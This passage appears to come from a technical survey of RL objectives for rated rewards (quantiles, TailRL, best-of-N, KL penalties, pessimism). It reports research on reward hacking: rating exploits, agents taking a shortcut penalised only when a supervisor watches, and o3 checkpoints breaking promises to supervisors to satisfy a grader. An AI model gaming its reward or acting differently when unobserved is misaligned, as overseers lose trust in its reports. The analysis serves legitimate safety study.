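A developer might hope to escape the labels by drawing thresholds from some other distribution, with density w. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the same as relabelling the rewards. Give each reward t the new label W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(s) ds. Since W is increasing, a response exceeds τ on the old scale exactly when it exceeds W(τ) on the new one. Substituting u = W(τ) then gives

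∫₀¹ w(τ) log P(R > τ) dτ = ∫₀¹ log P(W(R) > u) du.

Doubling the weight on the step from 4 to 5 has the same effect as doubling the gap between those two labels. With a uniform distribution of thresholds, the developer doesn't have to choose another setting but has to accept the spacing already in the labels.

The same holds for a wide class of objectives. Ramasubramanian and colleagues write the mean, the best of k and TailRL in a common form, which on a rating scale is

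g₁φ(P(R ≥ 2)) + g₂φ(P(R ≥ 3)) + … + g_{K−1}φ(P(R ≥ K)),

apart from constants. Here φ(p) is p for the mean, 1 − (1 − p)^k for the best of k and log p for TailRL. The lower of two also fits, with φ(p) = p². Whenever φ is strictly increasing and finite, one policy beats another under every spacing only if it first-order stochastically dominates it, by the same argument as for the mean. These objectives change how much each part of the distribution counts, but they make no more comparisons independent of spacing than the mean does. A quantile escapes because its φ is a step, equal to 1 when p exceeds 1 − α and 0 otherwise. The gaps up to the quantile then add up to the label of a single category.

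### Where TailRL helped

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on four tasks, mainly against GRPO and RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses.

| Task | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a box around an object in a photo | Overlap with the correct box | TailRL with 16 samples per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024 |
| Finding the shortest path through a text maze | Closeness to the goal and length of the path | TailRL learned from starting policies that succeeded 0.01% of the time, where GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably |
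| Clicking the right item on a screen | Closeness to the target, with bonuses for a hit and correct format | TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 clicks for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion one |
| Making C++ programs faster | Speedup if correct, otherwise 0 | The best of 1,024 programs was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO |

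The advantage depended on good responses being rare. In the maze task, the methods performed similarly once the starting policy succeeded often enough. In the clicking task, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with a single attempt.

On the programming task, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect at the start, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, which safely earns a reward of 1. With TailRL, it kept trying risky rewrites and produced fewer correct programs, but its mean reward reached 2.92, higher than with GRPO or RLOO, even though those methods are designed to maximize expected reward. GRPO and RLOO did worse because they got stuck during training, so the result doesn't show that expected reward was the wrong goal.

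The rewards in these tasks are physical measurements such as overlap and speed, so the differences between their values have some meaning. But rewarding the logarithm of the speedup would give a different objective, and the experiments didn't include such alternatives.

### Separate thresholds for noisy ratings

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) apply a similar idea to the 1-to-10 ratings of AI judges, mainly to cope with noise. They had a 30-billion-parameter model rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and repeated every rating 16 times. To measure how consistently the model ranked the responses, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. The median was only 0.614.

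With GRPO, one stray rating shifts the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. ODRPO instead treats "at least 2", "at least 3" and so on as separate pass-or-fail rewards, calculates an advantage for each, and adds the advantages together. If a response that deserves a 6 is rated 7, only the "at least 7" reward changes.

ODRPO depends on the spacing of the ratings as well as their order, because it adds up one threshold for each whole number. If a developer changed the labels 1 to 5 to 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the step from the worst category to the next would cross six thresholds and count six times. Renumbering the categories from 1 to 5 first would prevent this, but giving each step one threshold is also a choice of weights. The versions with reported results also weight each threshold by how evenly it splits the current responses and by the square root of its rating, so the effective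 spacing shifts as the policy improves.

The gains were mostly modest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 46.9% with GRPO to 47.5% or 48.1%, depending on the weighting. The MaxRL version of one weighting raised the factual grounding score from 14.2% to 16.0% but lowered the instruction-following score from 66.1% to 64.5%.

### Training for best-of-N use

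Many developers sample N responses at deployment and give the user the one with the highest reward. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, argue that training should then maximize the expected highest reward among N responses. N may be in the hundreds, but far fewer samples per prompt are feasible during training. The number of training samples determines how many terms MaxRL and TailRL optimize, whereas Li and colleagues extrapolate from a small number of samples to a larger N.

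They assume that the upper part of each prompt's reward distribution has the shape of a normal curve. The expected best of N is then close to

μ_top + c · σ_top,

where μ_top and σ_top are the mean and standard deviation of the top share of rewards, and c depends on N and the size of that share. With the top quarter and N = 128, c is about 2.7. Training with 64 samples therefore estimates both quantities from the best 16. The method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), raises the probability of responses in this top group according to how much they increase the estimate. If the assumption holds, its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training samples, and a more elaborate version reduces the bias faster.

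In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 64 samples per prompt and tested it on 250 new prompts. The average best-of-128 reward was 13.72 for TEA, 12.15 for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and 13.12 for GRPO with it. The strongest earlier method designed for best-of-N use reached 12.51. TEA also had the highest reward for a single response, so its advantage didn't come only from the extreme tail. With 16 training samples per prompt, TEA still beat GRPO by 0.87 points at best-of-512.

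With 64 training samples, setting the target to N = 128 improved best-of-512 by 1.52 points over GRPO, while setting it to 512, the number of samples used later, improved it by 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the trade-off between bias and noise in small samples, and treat N as a setting for how much to emphasize the tail.

TEA depends more than the mean does on the spacing between rewards, because it uses squared distances between them and assumes a normal tail. A nonlinear relabelling of the rewards generally makes a normal tail non-normal. The assumption also makes little sense for five-point ratings, because no response can score above 5, however many the developer samples.

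Ratings with a clear pass mark allow a simpler objective. If each answer passes with probability p, the best of N passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which increases with p. On a single prompt, the policy with the highest acceptance probability is therefore best for every N, and no labels are needed. N matters only for trade-offs between prompts. In the MaxRL example, the policy with pass rates of 90% and 20% on two prompts is better for a single answer. With four answers per prompt, however, it passes 80% of the time on average, compared with 94% for the policy that passes half the time on both. A developer can train directly for a given N with pass@N, or use MaxRL to cover a range of values of N.

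All these calculations assume the reward is accurate, but selecting the best of many responses also selects for errors in the reward. To check their results, Li and colleagues had a separate AI judge compare the selected responses. At best-of-128, TEA's response had a higher reward than that of GRPO without division on 78% of prompts, but the judge preferred it on only 61%. Against GRPO with division, the figures were 63% and 54%, and with 250 prompts a 54% preference could easily be due to chance.

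## Which objectives resist reward hacking

A reward model makes an error of size when it exaggerates or shrinks the gap between two responses but keeps them in the right order, and an error of rank when it scores a worse response above a better one. Some functionals protect well against errors of size, but errors of rank are much harder to guard against because a functional is computed only from the measured rewards.

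### Errors of size

Suppose a reward model with no upper limit gives a score of 1,000 to 2% of policy A's outputs, all of them genuine 4s, so the responses are still ranked correctly. The mean rises from 3.25 to about 23.2, while the median stays at 3. Training on the mean would now allow terrible trades, since one more score of 1,000 in place of a 4 offsets 332 answers that fall from a 4 to a 1.

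Statisticians measure this kind of robustness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move a statistic arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because even a tiny share of false values can move the mean any distance if they are extreme enough, and one half for the median. Raising the α-quantile without limit requires corrupting more than a share 1 − α of the outputs, while lowering it without limit requires corrupting a share α. A policy in training gains only from raising it, so the 0.1-quantile is very robust to hacking, which would have to corrupt more than 90% of the outputs to raise it without limit. Errors in the other direction affect it much more easily. If the reward model wrongly scores a tenth of a good policy's answers at −1,000, the 0.1-quantile is also −1,000. Rostek lists robustness to extreme values as one of the two main advantages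 of quantiles, along with ordinality.

Other functionals fall in between. A's CVaR at 0.1 stays at 2.5 because it averages only the worst outputs. The expected value of the lower of two rewards rises from 2.99 to 3.39, while that of the higher rises from 3.51 to 42.9.

A quantile's robustness advantage over the mean largely disappears on a five-point scale, where moving 2% of outputs from 1 to 5 raises the mean by only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. Robustness is therefore a good reason to prefer a quantile for the raw scores of a Bradley–Terry model, which are unbounded, but a weak reason for five-point ratings.

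### Errors of rank

Now suppose A finds an exploit, a kind of answer that the rating system gives a 5 but that deserves a 1. If exploits replace a fraction e of A's outputs, chosen at random, the measured scores change as follows.

| Share of exploits | True mean | Measured mean | Median | 0.1-quantile | Probability of 3 or better | Probability of 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
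| 0.1 | 3.03 | 3.43 | 3 | 3 | 0.955 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.58 | 3.78 | 4 | 3 | 0.965 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 4.30 | 5 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 4.83 | 5 | 4 | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The measured mean gains 1.75e, or 0.44e when rescaled to run from 0 to 1 like a probability. The probability of a 3 or better gains only 0.05e, because 95% of A's honest answers already pass, but the probability of a 4 or better gains 0.70e. An acceptance probability can thus give a weaker or stronger incentive to hack than the mean, depending on how many honest answers already meet the standard.

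The median doesn't change until e exceeds about 0.29, when A's cumulative probability at a rating of 3, which is 0.70(1 − e), falls below one half. The 0.1-quantile doesn't change until e exceeds about 0.86.

These thresholds offer limited protection. A policy that replaces only its 3s with exploits, instead of a random selection of answers, raises the median with 20% exploits and the 0.1-quantile with 60%. The width of a plateau also depends partly on how the policy's rewards happen to be distributed. If a policy earned a 3 in 51% of cases and a 4 in the rest, 2% exploits would raise its median. Nor does a plateau discourage exploits, since a developer who looked only at the median would see no difference between A and a version with 28% exploits, whose true mean is 2.62.

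Every measured objective reaches its maximum at e = 1. This holds for any functional that respects stochastic dominance, because a policy that always scores 5 dominates every other policy on the measured scale. The choice of functional changes how much a few exploits raise the objective, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

An acceptance probability has the same weakness, even when the reward is trained to predict acceptance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits such a reward into true and spurious parts and gives a small example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

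Some exploits work nearly every time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid-based tasks where the agent sees one reward and a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. One task has a shortcut through a hazardous area that the observed reward penalizes only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Training smaller models with reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two scores, and neither finer credit assignment nor prompts to explore fixed the problem. The paper did not test quantile objectives, but when no supervisor is present, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route on every attempt. Its reward distribution therefore dominates, and a quantile objective could not rank the safe route higher.

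### What a KL penalty does to the plateaus

If the reference policy rarely produces exploits, a KL penalty should turn a plateau into a barrier, because exploits that earn no reward there would lower the objective. Past the barrier, however, the objective could rise again.

Let A be the reference policy, and suppose it already produces the exploit once in a million answers. A developer who maximizes the median minus β · KL can raise the median from 3 to 4 honestly, by making A's genuine 4s more common, at a cost of about 0.09 units of KL. Raising it to 5 requires exploits in just over half of all answers. That costs

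0.5 · log(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 · log(0.5) ≈ 6.2 units.

Raising the median by the last point therefore requires about 6.1 extra units, which becomes worthwhile when β falls below 1/6.1, or about 0.16. At that value, the share of exploits in the best policy jumps from almost zero to one half, whereas with the mean it grows smoothly. The table gives the share of exploits in the best policy for each objective, where "≈ 0" means less than one in 100,000.

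| β | Mean | Median | 0.1-quantile | 3 or better | 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 50% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 50% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.08 | 47% | 50% | 90% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 50% | 90% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

At β = 0.15, optimizing the median gives a much lower true average rating than optimizing the mean (about 2.1 versus 4.0). Once half the answers are exploits, the quality of the other half doesn't affect the median, so optimizing it gives no reason to keep those answers good. A learner that improves in small steps might never reach that point, because partial progress doesn't raise the median, but a better search would remove this protection.

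The acceptance probability resists reward hacking best because it saturates above the cutoff. Exploits stay as rare among the passing answers as they were in the reference policy, at roughly one in a million for a cutoff of 3 and one in 300,000 for a cutoff of 4. This holds for any β above zero. Without a KL penalty, a policy that produces only exploits scores as well as one that always passes without them.

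The protection also depends on whether honest answers can pass the cutoff. If the cutoff is 5, only the exploit passes, and at β = 0.05 it makes up 99.8% of the optimal policy's answers. Flattery will stay common if it passes the cutoff and the reference policy already flatters people in a tenth of its answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of how large the errors in the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that the effect of stronger optimization depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for power laws.

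If the reference policy's reward is heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. One way to construct such a policy is to raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above some level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(c/(t · P(R > t))), which approaches zero as t grows. For example, if the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, raising the total probability of responses with rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds more than 10 to the mean, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10.

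A policy whose extreme rewards are due to error can be no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty for diverging from the reference policy makes true utility grow without bound.

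This construction would usually leave a quantile unaffected, because it changes a vanishing share of the outputs. The same holds for any objective with a bounded reward, provided the bound applies to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because a few enormous rewards are enough to reach the cap, and the policy can then keep KL divergence low by staying close to the reference.

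Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore don't explain the overoptimization that earlier experiments had found in models like these. The researchers suspect instead that errors and utility are not independent.

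When a reward model's errors depend on response quality, very high scores can come mostly from bad responses, even if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose good responses have normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while bad responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model then scores the good response higher in about two thirds of good-bad pairs. But a bad response is about 1,500 times as likely as a good one to score 6, because the scores of bad responses vary more.

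### Bounding the reward

Reward shaping applies a fixed function to the reward model's scores before training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a function that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response. A score of 1,000 then counts as 1, and a response as good as the reference counts as 0.5.

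A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a very light KL penalty. An AI judge then compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. An unchanged model would score 50%.

| Reward used in training | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
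| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score from five averaged reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward failed completely even though clipping limits the score, possibly because the limits move with the running mean and so keep rising as the policy hacks the reward. The log-sigmoid transformation, from an earlier paper, has an upper limit but no lower one, and it puts most weight on avoiding bad responses. It did not stop the decline in quality in this experiment.

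PAR helped less in other settings. It made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse when trained on the raw score. Its effect was also smaller with GRPO, which doesn't train a separate network to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues take the GRPO result as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping that network stable. The best checkpoint with PAR was not much better than the best one without it. PAR mainly kept quality high for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

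For a given reference response, PAR is an increasing function of the score, so it relabels scores without reordering them. This works only because the mean depends on the gaps between labels. It would not change a policy's ranking by a quantile. In the KL example, reducing the gap between a 4 and a 5 from 1 to 0.2 cuts the share of exploits at β = 0.1 from 7% to about one in 40,000. But genuine 5s lose the same amount of weight, and the exploit still ranks first.

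Kwa and colleagues raise a related objection to bounding the reward. If the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a bounded reward gives an agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Bounding then removes one error in the reward but introduces another, because it understates the worst losses.

### Selection by rank can still be hacked

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so no increasing transformation of them can change its choice. This ordinal invariance does not protect against reward hacking, since best-of-N is still vulnerable to it.

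Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show exactly when it isn't. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose measured score is at percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected true reward of the selected response is

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weighting concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, nearly half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. V_N can fall as N increases only if Q falls somewhere, which means that higher-scoring responses are worse on average over some range. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a test at N = 30 could miss a problem that becomes severe at N = 1,000.

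Their results also show how V_N depends on the tails of the error distribution as N grows. When independent errors are added to a bounded true reward, V_N keeps improving if the errors are normal. It levels off if they are Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially, and eventually returns to the average of a random response if they are heavy-tailed. If errors vary most among bad responses, as in the two-group example above, even normal errors can push V_N below that average.

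Such failures were uncommon in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with objectively correct answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole set. For one reward model, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. For three others, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. In those six combinations, capping N using half of the data raised accuracy on the other half by about 9 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as their new measure of the top of the curve, so standard tests often reveal a poor reward model.

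Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They look for the hacking threshold, the value of N beyond which true reward declines. True reward can change direction more than once as N grows if Q does, so their claim that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too strong. Gui and colleagues proved the weaker statement that V_N has no more peaks and troughs than Q.

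When true reward has a single peak as selection increases, a developer can find it with HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues. HedgeTune uses a sample of responses with both measured and true rewards to solve for the point where more selection stops helping. It can tune N in best-of-N or a softer rule that picks response i with probability proportional to e^(λr_i), where a smaller λ gives the measured reward r_i less weight. One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relation between measured and true reward reversed for the top 5%. From about N = 50, the tuned soft rule gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. True reward also rose and then fell with reward models trained on noisy preference labels, though not in every run. When the measured reward was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which ignores it entirely.

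Hedging of this kind needs some true rewards, from people or a stronger judge. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses the shape of the measured scores near their maximum to adjust how aggressively to select. This requires no true rewards, but the shape of the scores alone is not enough to determine whether the top-scoring responses are good.

### Do upper-tail objectives raise exposure?

Objectives that favor the best few responses would seem more exposed to exploits, and the arithmetic supports this. The table shows how fast each objective rises in the example when A first starts to use the exploit, in points per unit of e. (The acceptance probabilities run only from 0 to 1, so their figures should be multiplied by 4 for a fair comparison.)

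| Objective | Initial gain |
|---|---|
| Probability of 3 or better | 0.05 |
| Lower of two | 0.52 |
| Probability of 4 or better | 0.70 |
| Mean | 1.75 |
| Higher of two | 2.99 |
| Best of 16 | 16.1 |
| TailRL with 16 samples | 18.4 |

With best-of-16 as the objective, the incentive to exploit the reward is strong at first but soon fades, because exploits in 10% of answers already yield about four fifths of the possible gain. But if the developer also deploys the model with best-of-16 selection, a 10% exploit rate gives the user an 81% chance of receiving an exploit.

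The claim that upper-tail training makes hacking worse in practice is an inference. It depends on how many of the rare, top-scoring responses are good, because a rare genuine 5 would raise each objective exactly as much as the exploit does. The TailRL experiments of Ramasubramanian and colleagues used physical measurements as rewards, which leave less room for false 5s than a learned reward model does. The inference is consistent with the gap that Li and colleagues found between the reward and a separate judge when they trained for best-of-N use.

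*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical support. It assumes that reward-model errors change the ranking of responses but not the overall distribution of scores, as happens with percentile ranks, and derives the true quality of the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a correct ranking gives an average true percentile of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses barely changes this average, but reversing the best half lowers it to 0.60, not far above the reference policy's 0.50. These results are for the ordinary expected reward, whose optimal policy already puts exponentially more weight on higher scores. Upper-tail objectives increase that weight further.

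Zhang and colleagues respond by improving the reward. They had GPT-4.1 write a checklist for each prompt, then refine it by looking for what distinguished one excellent response from another. Refining the checklists raised win rates against a stronger model from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so these gains mostly reflect better agreement with its preferences. On a separate medical benchmark based on experts' criteria, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

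### Policies that aim at the grader

The calculations so far assume that training finds exploits by chance. A capable model may instead form beliefs about how its grader works and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards and what users or developers want. The model is seeking reward to the extent that the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what their documents said the grader rewards.

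They applied the test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the behavior that the grader was said to reward was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

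This tendency matters for the choice of functional because a plateau stops only a policy that must cross it in small steps. A model that understands the grader could move straight to an exploit in most or all of its answers. It could also adapt to a new objective. Under an acceptance probability, for instance, it would look for the easiest answer that passes. Højmark and colleagues did not compare objectives, so this too is an inference. Their results do show that a model's behavior can change when its belief about the grader changes, without further reward.

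### Raters who misreport

People who supply the ratings may also try to influence the result. Here the distribution is across raters. A rule for combining their ratings is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their opinion.

Rostek gives the example of a planner who asks N citizens how dense a highway network they want, from 0 to 1. Each citizen's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If the planner builds to the average answer, citizens exaggerate to pull the average toward their own ideal. Those with ideals above ½(1 + 1/N) answer 1, and those with ideals below ½(1 − 1/N) answer 0. With ten citizens, only those with ideals between 0.45 and 0.55 give any other answer, so the planner learns little more than whether each citizen wants a dense or a sparse network.

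If the planner commits to the median, no citizen can do better than by answering honestly. A citizen whose ideal is above the median changes nothing by answering higher, and can only lower the result by answering below the median. The same is true of any other quantile. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the mean for every number of citizens, even though the planner wanted to maximize total welfare and the mean of honest answers would have been ideal for that.

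In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin identified which rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their ideal outcome, when people like outcomes less the further they move from that ideal in either direction (single-peaked preferences). A rule that uses only the reported ideals and treats everyone alike is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports together with n + 1 fixed values, often called phantom votes. With five raters and six phantoms, placing three phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, while placing five at the bottom and one at the top gives the lowest rating.

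In majority judgment, a voting method devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, voters grade each candidate in words such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, with a further rule for ties. The method is strategy-proof for voters who care only that each candidate's final grade is close to the one they think the candidate deserves, but not for voters who care who wins.

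If three raters give one chatbot answer, X, grades of 5, 3 and 2, and give another, Y, grades of 4, 4 and 2 in the same order, the medians are 3 and 4. Y wins, although the first rater prefers X. If that rater gives Y a 1 instead of a 4, Y's median falls to 2 and X wins. Medians partly protect against this manipulation. Balinski and Laraki proved that a voter who prefers the losing candidate may be able to lower the winner's median or raise the loser's, but never both. In the example, the first rater has already graded X above its median, so a higher grade for X would not change that median.

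Raters in RLHF are likely to care about which behavior the policy learns. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters who each want the final policy to suit their own reward function. They show that under a standard method for combining raters' preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method, meaning one in which raters can't gain by lying, can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, however much data it has.

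To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can adjust each relevant feature of its behavior independently. Their method estimates each rater's reward function, takes the median of each coefficient across raters, and uses a pessimistic estimate to allow for limited data. A rater can still gain by lying, but if the comparisons cover the range of possible behavior well enough, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

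Taking the median across raters protects against a dishonest minority, but not against a mistake that most raters make sincerely. If three of five raters give flattery a 5, its median rating is 5.

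## Lower quantiles of uncertain reward estimates

If a reward model can estimate how far off its score for a response might be, a developer can use a low quantile of the possible rewards as the reward. This lowers the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an odd one has an estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Ranking by the mean puts the odd response first. If both distributions are normal, the 0.1-quantile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, or about 2.6 for the familiar response and 1.4 for the odd one. The familiar response ranks first at any quantile level below about 0.28.

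The odd response is still probably the better one, with a chance of about 69% if the two errors are independent. If the distributions are accurate, choosing it also gives a higher reward on average. The case for pessimism arises when a policy searches for high scores. Suppose 100 odd responses all deserve a 2, and their scores contain errors with a standard deviation of 2. Another 100 familiar responses all deserve a 3, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score will be about 7.0 among the odd responses and 3.8 among the familiar ones. Subtracting 1.28 standard deviations leaves 4.5 and 3.4, so ranking by the 0.1-quantile still favors an odd response. The quantile level would have to be below about 0.03 to prevent this, or below 0.004 with 1,000 responses of each kind. A stronger search may therefore require a lower level.

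### Averaging the quantiles

Training maximizes the average of these quantiles over the policy's outputs, and this average is not a quantile of the policy's own results. Suppose a policy draws half its answers from a large set of responses like the familiar one and half from a large set of responses like the odd one.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of the responses' 0.1-quantiles | 2.0 |
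| 0.1-quantile of the reward of one random answer | 2.3 |
| 0.1-quantile of the policy's average reward, if all errors rise and fall together | 2.0 |
| 0.1-quantile of the policy's average reward, if errors are independent | close to 3.5 |

Averaging the quantiles thus amounts to assuming that the reward model errs in the same direction on every answer. If the errors are instead independent, they mostly cancel over many answers, and the policy's average reward is much less uncertain than any single reward.

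The average also adds no caution about answers that are predicted with certainty to be bad. When a predicted rating has no uncertainty, every quantile equals that rating, so the objective is the ordinary mean. Policy C would then score 3.73 and beat A's 3.25, even though it gives the worst possible answer 9% of the time.

If a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest 0.1-quantile, the selection rule is ordinally invariant. But averaging the quantiles in training makes the result depend on the spacing between categories again, as averaging them over prompts did.

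### Disagreement and ignorance

Two responses can have the same distribution of predicted ratings for different reasons. Suppose half of all raters would give a crude joke a 5 and the other half a 1. Suppose also that everyone would give an obscure piece of code a 5 if it works and a 1 if it fails, and the reward model assigns equal probability to each outcome. Both responses have a 0.1-quantile of 1. More data would resolve the uncertainty about the code's rating, but raters would still disagree about the joke.

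An ensemble whose members each predict a distribution can separate the two. The total variance is the average variance within the members' distributions plus the variance between their means. For the joke, every member should predict an even split between 1 and 5, so all the variance is within members. For the code, half the members might predict a 1 with certainty and the other half a 5, so all the variance is between members.

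Penalizing the variance between ensemble members discourages the policy from relying on guesses about the reward, while penalizing the variance within each member discourages answers that people disagree about. That disagreement has little to do with errors in the reward.

### Three ways to estimate the distribution

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen quantile directly, using the asymmetric penalty described earlier. The α-quantile minimizes the expected penalty. Raising a prediction slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − α when the true rating is lower and reduces it at a rate of α when the true rating is higher, so the two effects balance when the true rating is lower with probability α.

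Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applied this to 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and safety. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear models, one for each level from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, using up to 60,000 ratings and the internal features of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. A small network then weights the attributes according to the prompt, and the final 0.05-quantile is the weighted sum of the attributes' 0.05-quantiles.

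That last step can hide conflicts between attributes. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, the sum is 0.5 at every level, just as it would be for a response that everyone finds mediocre. On RewardBench, the model scored 91.2% and a similar model that predicts a single value per attribute scored 90.8%, so modelling the distribution made little difference to ordinary accuracy.

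Ensembles of reward models estimate ignorance about the reward. Developers commonly use the members' lowest score for a response, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, close to the 0.12-quantile. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so developers need to give the members a common zero point before comparing their scores.

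The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes its probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9 from a language model's own probabilities for those digits. It learns from pairs. Training increases the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn independently for the rejected response:

P(S_c > S_r) = Σ_i p_c(i) · [p_r(1) + … + p_r(i − 1)],

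where p_c and p_r are the two rating distributions. This loss depends only on the order of the ratings. However, comparisons may not determine the distribution. If people prefer a response to a certain 5 in 70% of comparisons, it might earn a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 1 otherwise, or a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 4 otherwise. Its 0.1-quantile could be 1 or 4.

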